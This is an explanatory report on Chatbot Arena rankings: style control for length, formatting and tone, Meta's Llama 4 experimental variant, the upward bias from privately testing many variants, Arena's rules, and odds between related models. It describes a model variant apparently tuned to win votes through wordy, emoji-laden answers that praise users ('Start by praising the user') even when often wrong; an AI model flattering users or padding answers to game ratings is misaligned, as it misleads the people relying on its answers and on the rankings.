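Very negative answers did better than both negative and neutral ones. Arena attributes this to people who ask for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me", and reward the model that plays along. Some very negative answers may also do well because they are correct. In Arena's own example, a user asked when Egypt had been moved across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model replied, bluntly but correctly, that this had never happened and that the question was nonsense.

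Its example of a merely negative answer has the opposite problem. The answer begins with a rebuke to the user for including an unnecessary detail in a riddle, then wrongly gives the number of a girl's sisters as seven instead of one. A voter could have rejected it for its tone or its arithmetic.

The win rates in the table therefore can't isolate tone, and they also don't control for length or for which model wrote the answer. The regression controls for both. Its coefficients are 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. These coefficients don't convert directly into the effect of a change of tone on the win rate. If LMArena standardized the tone labels like the other features, the size of one unit depends on how common each label is.

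Tone also overlaps with length and formatting. When LMArena left out length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose to 0.042 and the coefficient for a neutral tone fell to −0.046. Emoji had almost no effect in either version, so voters seem to like the enthusiasm rather than the emoji.

With tone included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. The length coefficient was 0.238, close to the previous August's 0.249, even though many of the models were new.

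### Style control as the default

Arena has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes another arena that rates models the same way. The second arena uses the four original features, each counted over every turn of the battle. None of them measures tone, although LMArena said in April 2025 that it would soon add sentiment control to every category.

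Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The default is the ranking with style control, except for search. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently in search, so it went back to the ranking without style control while it studied why.

Other arenas have adopted the method. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes an arena that occasionally asks people to compare their current model's answer with another model's. The arena controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, uses style control by default.

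In *RSI Arena*, the win rate expected from a style-controlled score gap holds only when the two answers do not differ in style. Real answers do differ, so the gap alone doesn't predict how often voters will choose each model. If the September 2026 table is Arena's default view, which controls for style, the leader's expected 52% win rate against the eighth-place model applies only to answers that are equally long and equally formatted. Predicting real votes would require either the ranking without style control or information about the style of both answers.

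### Bias or quality?

LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational. It used the answers that models happened to write and the votes they received, and did not vary length while keeping everything else the same. In its example, a model explains its steps on a reasoning question, which makes the answer longer and may also make it better. A regression that includes only length will attribute some of the effect of the reasoning to length.

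Including the models' scores in the regression doesn't solve this problem, because the style coefficients then depend mainly on how each model's results vary between its own answers. If a model refuses one request in a single line and answers the next in full, it will probably lose the first battle and win the second. The regression counts this as evidence that longer answers win. The resulting coefficient then lowers the scores of models that habitually write long answers, even if their extra text is useful.

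Style control can also correct too little. This would happen if the extra text were mostly padding that made answers worse, because voters' preference for length would then be stronger than the coefficient suggests.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested the method on 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA. They reconstructed the text each voter had seen when voting and left out anything the models wrote later. Besides length and formatting, they measured readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. They measured variety as the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words, which depends little on an answer's total length.

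When bold text was considered alone, a response with one standard deviation more of it than its opponent had 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% after controlling for the other formatting features, and to 11% after also controlling for length and language. The estimates for headers and lists fell even more, by about 60%, after controlling for the other formatting features. These features appear together so often that the votes can't show how much each contributes.

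In the full regression, the same lead in length raised the odds by 8.3%, and in varied vocabulary by 16.8%. Vocabulary thus mattered more than length on Compar:IA, while length had the largest effect on Chatbot Arena. The length figures for the two platforms are not comparable, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardized the raw difference in tokens rather than the relative difference.

In their results, extra length seems to help most when answers are short, which supports LMSYS's reason for using relative differences. A one-standard-deviation lead in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones.

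Presentation also only weakly predicts individual votes. A regression on model identity and response formatting correctly predicted the winner in 63.5% of battles, and adding length and all the language features raised this to 64.2%. But a small effect can change a model's rank substantially when it favors the same model in thousands of battles. The full set of controls moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's live ranking in July 2026, turning on the site's style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

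This result supports style control only if one already expects GPT-5.3 to be the better model. For firmer evidence, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. If style control removed mainly bias, the controlled ranking should agree with those benchmarks better than the uncontrolled one does. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means exactly the same order.

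| Benchmark | Models compared | No control | Formatting control | All controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Controlling for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's agreement with all seven benchmarks. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, and neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium was among the models matched to the broadest benchmark, the Epoch index. The comparison doesn't show that style control makes a ranking worse, but it also doesn't support the idea that a controlled ranking is a purer measure of ability.

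One reason may be that good formatting is part of a good answer. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar signals help people learn from teaching material. Bold text that helps a voter find the main point is useful in the same way, though choosing between two chatbots is a different task from learning.

The data fit this idea in one respect. With all features included, using more bold text than the opposing response was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one message, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several. Voters who have seen a model respond to follow-up questions have more than its formatting to judge it by. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, so the difference may come from the kinds of prompts that lead to long ones.

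People also differ in how much they value length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they want from AI with the answers they rate highly. Length carried more weight in the ratings than any other feature, although it was not included in the survey of priorities. In their own words, 32% of participants praised detail and 12% praised brevity. Those who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. Arena's regression uses one length coefficient for everybody, so it undercorrects the votes of people who love long answers and overcorrects the rest.

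Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing rankings with and without style control and describing the correction as a choice, which seems right. Neither ranking measures correctness, but the one without style control shows which models' answers people like, and the one with it may be more useful to a reader who plans to instruct every model to write short, plain text.

### Experiments with controlled answers

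Researchers can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance how the answers differ. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) used a language model to write deliberately flawed answers. Some contained factual errors, some were too short and some had grammatical mistakes. Crowd workers, experts and language models then compared the answers.

The answers with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or ungrammatical. Wu and Aji had planted the errors, so better substance can't explain the preference for the more polished answers. The comparison with short answers is less clear, because they also leave out information the reader may need.

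Wu and Aji proposed rating each quality, such as accuracy, separately and calculating an Elo score for each. This significantly improved judgments made by language models, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those made by crowd workers. Voters who haven't noticed an error won't lower a separate accuracy rating because of it.

*Worth the Wait?* (2026) separates an answer's delivery from its content by studying response time on a platform that sometimes replays a stored answer instead of having the model write a new one. In 93% of replays, the text matched an earlier answer from the same model to the same prompt word for word. Replayed answers were on average only 1.3% longer than fresh ones, and getting a replay was unrelated to who the visitor was, so the replays worked much like a randomized experiment. But the sample has only 1,005 decisive votes, enough to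 measure a single win rate to within about three percentage points, so the study could easily miss a small effect.

An arena could do the same for formatting by removing the bold text and headers from an answer for a random half of the voters and comparing the results. Length is harder to test, because nobody can double an answer without adding or repeating something. LMSYS said in 2024 that it was looking forward to running randomized trials of both. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues still listed an experiment of this kind as a next step. They predicted that if bold text and headers work by guiding the reader, removing them should change votes more after one message than after several.

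## Llama 4: many private variants and one published score

If voters reward long, formatted and friendly answers, a provider can tune a model to write them. In April 2025 Meta advertised the Arena score of a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation, and then released a different version, so users could learn little from the score about the model they could get. Meta had also tested many other variants on the arena in private, and a score picked as the best of many is probably too high.

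### The launch

Llama is Meta's family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Singh and colleagues, who were recording battles on the site at the time, counted 27 unreleased Meta models in the main arena in March 2025. They found another 16 in the arena for prompts with images.

On 5 April, Meta announced the small model Scout and the mid-size model Maverick in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). Its press release highlighted an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). That score put Maverick in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But it belonged to an "experimental chat version", which Meta described as "optimized for conversationality" and which users could not download.

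Meta partly disclosed this. Its announcement credited the score to an experimental chat version, and the model appeared on Arena as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. *Llama 4*, an analysis of the launch in the newsletter Interconnects, quotes the sentence from the announcement and calls it "sneaky". *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, points out that Meta gave no warning that the result did not come from the freely available model.

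Within days, Arena said in a statement (reproduced in Willison, 2025) that Meta's reading of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clear it had customized the model to appeal to voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to add the downloadable version to the arena, and said it would update its rules.

The downloadable Maverick scored about 1273. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found it in 32nd place on 12 April. The gap between the two versions was 1417 − 1273 = 144 points, which predicts

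P(experimental beats released) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−144/400)) = 0.70

Voters should therefore prefer the experimental version in about 70% of battles between the two. That is a large difference for two models with the same name, about the same as GPT-4-Turbo's lead over the older GPT-4-0613.

The fall from 2nd to 32nd place is harder to interpret. The Decoder notes that many scores in the table were nearly equal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* reports that the released Maverick also placed behind GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

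### What the published battles show

The 2,000 battles contain the prompts, both answers and the votes. The Decoder reports that the experimental Maverick consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers in them, with frequent emoticons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one reader who gave "Start by praising the user" as the recipe for winning votes.

In Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, a reviewer who went through the battles was baffled that voters consistently preferred answers that were too wordy and often wrong. This is one person's impression, with no count of the errors, but it fits Wu and Aji's experiment, in which raters judged short answers more harshly than factual errors.

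The results with style control support part of this explanation. The experimental version fell from second place to fifth, still far above 32nd, and its score was 1307 instead of 1417. The change in rank is more informative than the change in score. The two scores come from separate regressions in which every other model's score changed too, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much style contributed.

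The August 2024 coefficients give a rough estimate of how much of the 144-point gap style could explain. If the experimental version's answers exceeded the released version's by one standard deviation each in length, lists, headers and bold text, those differences would add about 43, 5, 4 and 3 points, or 55 in total, leaving 89 points unexplained. The rest could come from larger differences in length, answers that were better in some other way, or tone, since the experimental Maverick also dropped when LMArena controlled for tone.

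### Meta's explanations

Meta did not dispute that the two versions were different. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", and that the arena version was optimized for chat and "also performs well on LMArena". The spokesperson added that Meta had now released its open version and looked forward to seeing how developers would customize it.

A separate rumour spread that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then head of generative AI at Meta, denied this and said the uneven quality people were seeing came from unfinished implementations by the services hosting the model. The Arena result doesn't show that Meta trained on test sets, because a model can win votes through its style without having seen a test question.

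The Verge concluded that Meta had not explicitly broken Arena's rules. Simon Willison, the independent researcher who preserved Arena's statement, told the site that the score was "completely worthless to me" because he couldn't use the model that received it.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was very upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organization.

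LeCun's account confirms that Meta's use of a different model for a benchmark went beyond a single label on Arena. But he was probably not a direct witness. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he had said he had almost nothing to do with the language-model project after the first Llama. He was also leaving to start a company based on a rival approach. His quoted remarks do not explain how Meta used the scores of its 27 private variants.

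### An audit by a competitor

The count of 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Singh and colleagues published a few weeks after the launch. They combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of these records were votes that Arena had already released, without the prompts.

The evidence on private testing comes from a much smaller set of 5,800 battles, which the researchers collected from the live site between January and March 2025. The data included the models' responses about their own identity. In the main arena, the researchers found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, one from Reka, a small startup, and none from academic laboratories. They consider these counts conservative because they leave out Arena's specialized rankings.

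They also point to the rapid changes at the top of the leaderboard in November 2024. A Gemini model took first place on 14 November, ChatGPT-4o replaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini model took the lead the next day. A provider can hardly develop a new model in a week, so Google was probably testing several at once.

Several of the authors work for Cohere, which competes in the same arena and submitted five sets of models between March 2024 and March 2025. The authors disclose this and explain that the study began when one of these models, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in fewer battles than its commercial rivals. They asked the organizers about it in November 2024 and learned during those discussions that some providers were testing several variants privately.

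This gave them a reason to look for unfair treatment, and experience of how the arena dealt with a smaller provider. Their co-authors included researchers at Princeton, Stanford and MIT. The statistical argument does not depend on their motives, and anyone can check it.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

A score's standard error is the standard deviation of its chance error, and is about half the 95% margin. In the experiments described below, new models had margins of about ±21 points, so their standard error was about 11 points.

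Suppose a provider submits ten copies of a model whose true score is 1200 and publishes only the highest result. The chance that all ten score below 1200 is one in 2^10, or about 0.1%, so the published score will almost certainly be too high.

With two copies, the size of the effect is easy to see. At a standard error of 11, the two scores will on average be about 12 points apart. The higher one lies half that distance above their midpoint, and the midpoint is on average the true score, so publishing the better score gains about 6 points. For larger numbers of copies, the expected gain is

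gain = c × standard error

where c is the expected highest value among N draws from a standard bell curve. Singh and colleagues prove the general point, that the expected best score is always higher than the expected score of a single submission whenever there is any error at all. The table below works out the size of the gain for identical models with independent errors.

| Variants tested | c | Gain, standard error 11 | Gain, standard error 5 |
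|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

Testing ten variants instead of one gains 17 points, but going from ten to 27 adds only another 5. Collecting four times as many votes halves the gain.

A gain of 22 points raises a model's expected win rate in a battle only from 50% to 53%, but it is larger than the 13-point gap between first and eighth place in September 2026.

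Luck cannot explain most of Llama 4's 144-point gain. If Meta had submitted 27 identical models and published the best result, it would have gained only about 22 points at this standard error. Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores, so they could not tell whether Meta had chosen the experimental version because of its Arena result.

### Two experiments on the live arena

Singh and colleagues tested the effect in March 2025 by submitting private variants of Cohere's Aya Vision models. They first submitted two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model without telling Arena that the copies were identical. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a common measure of model size.) One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

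Both scores had margins of roughly ±21 points, which puts a margin of about ±30 on the 17-point difference between them. Identical models would differ by at least 17 points in roughly one pair out of four, so nothing went wrong with Arena's measurement. But a provider that published only the higher score would have moved up four places without improving its model.

The second experiment used two different checkpoints (states saved during or after training) of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both were candidates for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some internal benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them.

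This 38-point difference has a margin of about ±34, so it is probably real, but it could be anywhere from a few points to about 70. A difference of 38 points would mean that voters prefer the better checkpoint in 55% of battles. Singh and colleagues consider this the more realistic case because a provider would normally test variants that differ, to learn more from the votes.

One pair of each kind is too few to measure the average benefit. The first pair illustrates the effect of chance, and the second shows that two versions a company considers similarly good can differ noticeably in the arena.

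### The disputed simulation

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also simulates private testing but reports two inconsistent results. A summary box puts the gain from testing 10 variants at about 100 points, while the main text puts the gain from testing 20 at about 50 points. Testing more variants cannot reduce the gain, so the two figures cannot both describe the same simulation.

By the formula above, a gain of 100 points from ten variants would require their measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require about 27. Even the smaller value is more than twice the standard error in the Aya Vision experiments, so luck in the votes alone cannot produce either gain, and the simulated variants must also differ in strength.

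In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected to the larger figure. It said the original plot came from bell curves with an average of 1200 and a spread that the authors picked arbitrarily. A wider spread would have produced a larger gain, regardless of what happened on the real site. LMArena was also discussing amendments with the authors, so the 100-point figure may be left over from an earlier version.

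The objection is right about the numbers. Neither 50 nor 100 points is an estimate of what providers have actually gained. The result of a second simulation by Singh and colleagues depends less on the exact spread. It shows that if two providers are nearly equal, the slightly weaker one can rank first by testing many variants while the stronger one submits a single model.

### Arena's reply

Arena accepted some of the criticism and promised to say explicitly that every provider may test several variants, to mark the models it had retired, and to label some scores "provisional" after private testing. It rejected most of the other claims, including some about data shares and the benefit of training on arena prompts.

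Arena estimated that private testing adds around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table of identical models supports this estimate. In September 2026, a model with 3,240 votes had a margin of ±10, or a standard error of about 5. With that error, the best of 50 identical models gains 11 points, assuming each collects about 3,000 votes. A provider that chose after fewer votes would gain more.

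Arena also argued that the bias disappears as new people vote on the released model. This is correct, because the fresh votes have no part in the selection. How quickly it happens depends on what Arena does with the old votes. If it keeps them, a score that is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes will still be almost 7 points too high after 2,000 fresh ones:

11 × 3,000 / (3,000 + 2,000) = 6.6

After 27,000 new votes, only about one point of the bias would remain. Arena could remove the bias from the start by discarding all the earlier votes, but a precise score would then take longer.

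The fresh votes also arrive after the launch and the first headlines. Meta advertised a score of 1417 on the day it announced the model. Later votes on the experimental version could have corrected for some of the luck in that score, but they would not have measured the model people were downloading.

Arena replied that the identical checkpoints' ranges overlapped and that the difference was ordinary statistical noise. It quoted slightly different figures, 1069 and 1054, and complained that the paper had left out the margins, which it now includes. Arena is right that the experiment doesn't show that the measurement is unreliable. But ordinary noise is enough for a provider to benefit from publishing only its best result, so the reply doesn't refute the paper's argument.

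Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any provider could submit as many public and private variants as capacity allowed, and that big laboratories submit more because they develop more. Counting vision models, Arena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for xAI or OpenAI. This makes it hard to argue that Arena had shut Cohere out, but it doesn't show that smaller groups knew they could test private variants too. Singh and colleagues found that Cohere's first private variants were the ones it submitted for their study.

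The two sides also disagreed about whether the policy had been secret. Arena said it had published rules on 1 March 2024 for testing unreleased models, which answers the charge that private testing itself was undisclosed. But in the same reply, Arena promised that a future version of the rules would state explicitly that providers could test multiple variants. This suggests that the existing rules had not made that clear.

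Arena added that it had always published results only for publicly available models. This claim is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick, which held second place in April although the public could not download it.

### When the variants really differ

Arena's strongest argument is that finding the best variant is useful. A provider often finishes development with several variants that are good at different things. If voters clearly prefer one and the provider releases it, users get a model they like better, and its higher score is partly deserved.

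The calculation for identical models leaves out this benefit. Suppose that 27 variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the standard error is again 11. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²), or about 23 points, and the best will be about 46 points above the average. On average, about 11 of those points are luck, and the other 35 reflect a real advantage that should remain after many fresh votes.

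Fresh votes cannot remove the 35 points, and there is no statistical reason to remove them, because voters really do prefer this variant. Whether it is also the better model depends on why they prefer it. Users benefit if it gives clearer explanations. But if it makes the same mistakes and praises users more, private testing has helped the provider find the version that suits Arena best.

Arena replied that any non-trivial boost has to come from "substantial model improvements". The Llama 4 episode is a good reason to doubt this, because Meta chose not to release its experimental version even though it was much more popular with voters than the version it did release.

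Private testing can also be unfair to other providers even when the selected model is a real improvement. A laboratory that tests 27 variants can see which one voters prefer, which a laboratory with one submission has to guess. For this reason Singh and colleagues recommended a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time per provider. They also recommended that Arena permanently publish every variant's score, so that providers could not hide their weaker results.

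### What the rules allow now

Arena first revised its rules on 27 May 2025. The new policy (LMArena, 2025) let all providers test several variants before release, subject to the system's constraints. If a provider had tested more than ten in parallel, the released model's score was marked "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. Providers that tested ten or fewer avoided the label, although choosing the highest score among ten identical models already gives most of the possible benefit.

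The current version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, closes that gap by applying the "preliminary" label to every model that Arena has tested anonymously before release. It does not specify how many new votes a model needs before Arena removes the label.

The rules are stricter about releasing a different model. Arena can publish a score shortly before a model's official release, but only if several conditions hold:

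- The provider makes the model available for direct chat on Arena and publicly commits to a general release within two weeks.
- It confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.
- It keeps the model accessible to Arena for at least 30 days.

If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can retest the model. These conditions address what Meta did in April 2025, when it advertised a score for one version and released another. They still depend on the provider's written assurance or on someone noticing a difference. In Meta's case, outside researchers noticed when they read the documentation.

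Arena did not adopt the main recommendations on private testing. It sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and still shares their results only with the provider. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one.

A provider can also withdraw an unreleased model before Arena has collected enough votes for a stable score, whereas the test of a public model continues until Arena publishes the result. The provider can therefore drop variants that start badly and keep testing those that start well, which gives it another chance to benefit from luck.

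Arena also presents private testing as a service to its voters. It argues in its FAQ that AI companies would otherwise compare their variants internally, and that testing on Arena lets the public influence which ones advance. Voters do have that influence, but they never learn how the rejected variants scored.

### Paying customers

Since September 2025 Arena has also sold evaluations. When it announced the service, LMArena offered companies and AI laboratories detailed analyses of their models, samples of the feedback data and guaranteed delivery times. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this business had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, a figure that projects a recent period's income over a full year. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that the income depends on how much customers use the service, so it is not guaranteed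 to recur.

LMArena raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, nearly three times its valuation in its first funding round in May 2025, according to *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew). *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the company raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures.

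Arena therefore earns money from some of the companies it ranks. It has promised to evaluate every model by the same method regardless of commercial interests, keep the public ranking free, and offer flexible prices to open-weight developers and nonprofit institutions. The Llama 4 dispute predates the paid service, so it is not evidence that paying customers get better scores.

Arena still has a financial incentive to avoid a strict limit on private variants, because it earns more when laboratories buy more evaluations and a limit would restrict how much they can test. Its promise to score all models in the same way does not determine how many attempts each provider gets or whether the public sees the results of failed attempts.

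## Comparing close relatives and retired models

A company that chooses among private variants, or decides whether a new version should replace the old one, is comparing models that share much of their design and training. Arena scores predict votes between such models less accurately than votes between unrelated ones. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that the better of two related models wins more often than the scores imply.

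### Luce's axiom and the objection to it

The Bradley-Terry rule that odds multiply along a chain of models follows from Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under the axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available.

Suppose half of a city's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the city then adds a blue bus that differs only in color. Under the axiom, driving and the red bus must stay equally popular, so if the two buses are also equally popular, each option gets a third of the commuters. In reality, the blue bus would take its passengers from the red one, and half the commuters would still drive.

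The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, using two recordings of the same piece of music. It also applies when people see only two options at a time, as they do on Arena. For example, one of two recordings of a symphony might have slightly worse sound. Listeners might choose the better recording over a jazz album 50% of the time and the worse one 49% of the time, because that choice is mostly a matter of taste. Multiplying the odds gives the better recording a 51% chance of beating the worse one. But the two recordings differ only in sound quality, so nearly all listeners would choose the better one.

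### A multiplier for related models

Bakshi and colleagues test this idea by adding a multiplier, k, to the score gap:

log-odds that A wins = k × (a − b)

With k = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. A larger k means that votes between the two models are more one-sided than their scores imply. Giving every pair its own k would add too many multipliers to distinguish from the scores using the votes, so the researchers estimated one k for each kind of relationship and set k to 1 for unrelated models. They classified the relationships from the models' public names and documentation before using any votes.

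Their main estimates come from 1.14 million decisive votes cast between April 2023 and August 2024. The last column below converts each multiplier into the win rate it predicts for a model with a 100-point lead.

| Relationship | Example | Pairs | k (95% interval) | Wins with a 100-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 of March and June 2023 | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 69% |
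| Sizes of one generation | Llama 3 70B and 8B | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 67% |
| Same lab, different generation | Llama 3 70B and Llama 2 70B | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 66% |
| Unrelated | GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B | 2,465 | 1 | 64% |

The multiplier grows with the closeness of the relationship, as Debreu's argument predicts. Bakshi and colleagues also explain it with an older theory of choice by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In that theory, an answer's appeal is the model's score plus a random part that varies from one comparison to the next. If the random parts of two models are correlated, some of the randomness cancels out when a voter compares them, and the score gap matters more. For a correlation of ρ (rho),

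k = 1 / √(1 − ρ)

This version of the formula assumes zero correlation between unrelated models. A multiplier of 1.37 then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47, and 1.12 to about 0.20.

### Llama 3 70B against Llama 3 8B

Llama 3 70B and the smaller Llama 3 8B met in 7,797 battles that ended in a decisive vote, and the larger model won 64.7% of them. Their results against the same other models imply that it should have won only 60.3%.

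The larger model's odds of winning are 64.7 / 35.3 = 1.83 from the direct votes and 60.3 / 39.7 = 1.52 from the shared opponents. On Arena's scale, these are leads of 105 and 73 points. Their ratio, about 1.45, is the multiplier for this pair, and it is somewhat above the average for sizes. With so many votes, the margin of error on the 64.7% is only about one percentage point, so luck in the direct votes can't explain the difference.

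Bakshi and colleagues made the same comparison for every pair with at least three shared opponents, and measured the slope of the direct log-odds against the implied log-odds. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated models, so the Bradley-Terry prediction was almost exactly right on average. It was 1.28 for different versions of the same model, 1.23 for different sizes of the same model, and 1.10 for other models from the same lab.

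The experimental and released versions of Llama 4 Maverick were also close relatives. A multiplier of 1.37 would raise the experimental version's expected win rate against the released one from 70% to 76%. The true figure may lie between the two, because the experimental version wrote longer answers, and Bakshi and colleagues found that votes were less one-sided when two models' answers differed greatly in length.

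### Ties, timing and similar wording

Voters also called ties more often between related models, in 44% of battles between versions and 43% of battles between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Sometimes two near-copies answer so similarly that voters have no reason to prefer either, but when the answers differ, most voters prefer the same one.

The main estimates leave ties out, whereas LMSYS counted each tie as half a win. Counting ties that way lowers the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06 and hides part of the effect, because the extra ties between related models pull their results back towards 50%. For instance, if 43% of votes between the two Llama 3 models were ties, the larger model's 64.7% would become 58%.

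Launch timing could have produced a similar pattern. Arena often shows a new model in its first weeks, frequently against its predecessor, while its other battles may come later and from different voters. To rule this out, Bakshi and colleagues gave every model a separate score for each week. The multipliers barely changed, at 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13. Unrelated models that entered the arena within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

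The researchers then measured how similar two models' answers were in wording, meaning and formatting, and tested how well each measure predicted the multiplier. In the 2025 release of about 140,000 conversations, similarity of wording was the best predictor, and adding the family labels improved the prediction very little. In an earlier release of about 100,000 conversations from summer 2024, formatting predicted the multiplier slightly better than wording did, and the family labels still added information. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor in both releases.

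This is a correlation, so the wording may not be the cause. Models from one family write alike because they share training data and methods, and this shared training could also make their results similar in other ways.

The evidence from newer models is weaker. In the 2025 release, the multipliers are 1.24 for versions, 1.15 for sizes and 1.17 for other models from the same lab. Taken together, they differ from 1 by more than chance would explain, but this release has only a thirteenth as many votes. Among pairs with at least 50 decisive votes, the interval for versions ran from 0.97 to 2.37. The newer votes support the general finding, but they leave the size of the effect very uncertain and don't show the steady increase with closeness.

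### Testing the axiom with three answers

Each Arena battle compares only two answers, so the votes can't show whether a third option changes the odds between the other two. To test this part of Luce's axiom, Bakshi and colleagues used four language models as judges. Eight inexpensive models answered 200 Arena prompts, and the judges chose the best answer from sets of two or three, making 138,400 choices in all.

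Some sets of three contained two related models and an outsider. In the comparison sets, an unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the related models. The odds of choosing the outsider over the related model that stayed in both sets were about 10% higher when that model's relative was also present. The relative took more votes from it than the axiom allows, as in the red bus/blue bus example.

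The increase shrank to about 3% when the researchers compared choices within each prompt, and could have been due to chance. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, and this alone can produce the larger figure when choices are combined across prompts.

The same explanation might account for some of the effect on Arena. When Bakshi and colleagues sorted the prompts into 20 topics and let each model's score vary by topic, the multipliers did not disappear. But prompts within a topic still differ, and disagreement among voters about traits that relatives share could also produce the pattern. The votes show that one score per model gives the wrong odds for relatives, but the cause can't be determined from the votes alone.

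### Judging a new version against the old one

The effect hardly changes the overall ranking, because about 89% of the votes compare unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the 2024 scores for relatedness, scores moved by 2.2 points on average, and none moved by more than eight. No pair of versions or sizes swapped places.

A multiplier stretches the gap between two scores but leaves the same model ahead. So a developer can still use the scores to see which version voters probably prefer, but is likely to underestimate how strongly they prefer it. On votes the researchers kept out of the fit, the predicted log-odds between related models were about 9% too close to zero. For a pair with a predicted win rate of 62%, this is an error of about one percentage point.

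Individual pairs can differ far more. The scores of Yi-Large and its preview version, both from the Chinese company 01.AI, gave the preview a 55% chance of winning, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes. The margin of error is about six points either way, so even the low end is above the prediction.

The published multipliers work poorly for correcting the scores of new models. When Bakshi and colleagues applied multipliers estimated on older votes to later models, the multipliers tended to overshoot, and any improvement in the predicted odds was too small to detect.

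Collecting votes between the two versions avoids the problem. The researchers simulated a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one and can use a fixed number of decisive votes. The table gives the typical error of the estimated win rate, in percentage points.

| Decisive votes | Against other models, ordinary scores | Against other models, with multiplier | Directly against the old version |
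|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

With ordinary scores, more votes against other models reduce the error only to about 2.5 points, because the formula is wrong for close relatives. About 260 direct votes reduce the error to three points. The simulation assumes the estimated multipliers are correct, so it shows what they would mean in practice but doesn't test them.

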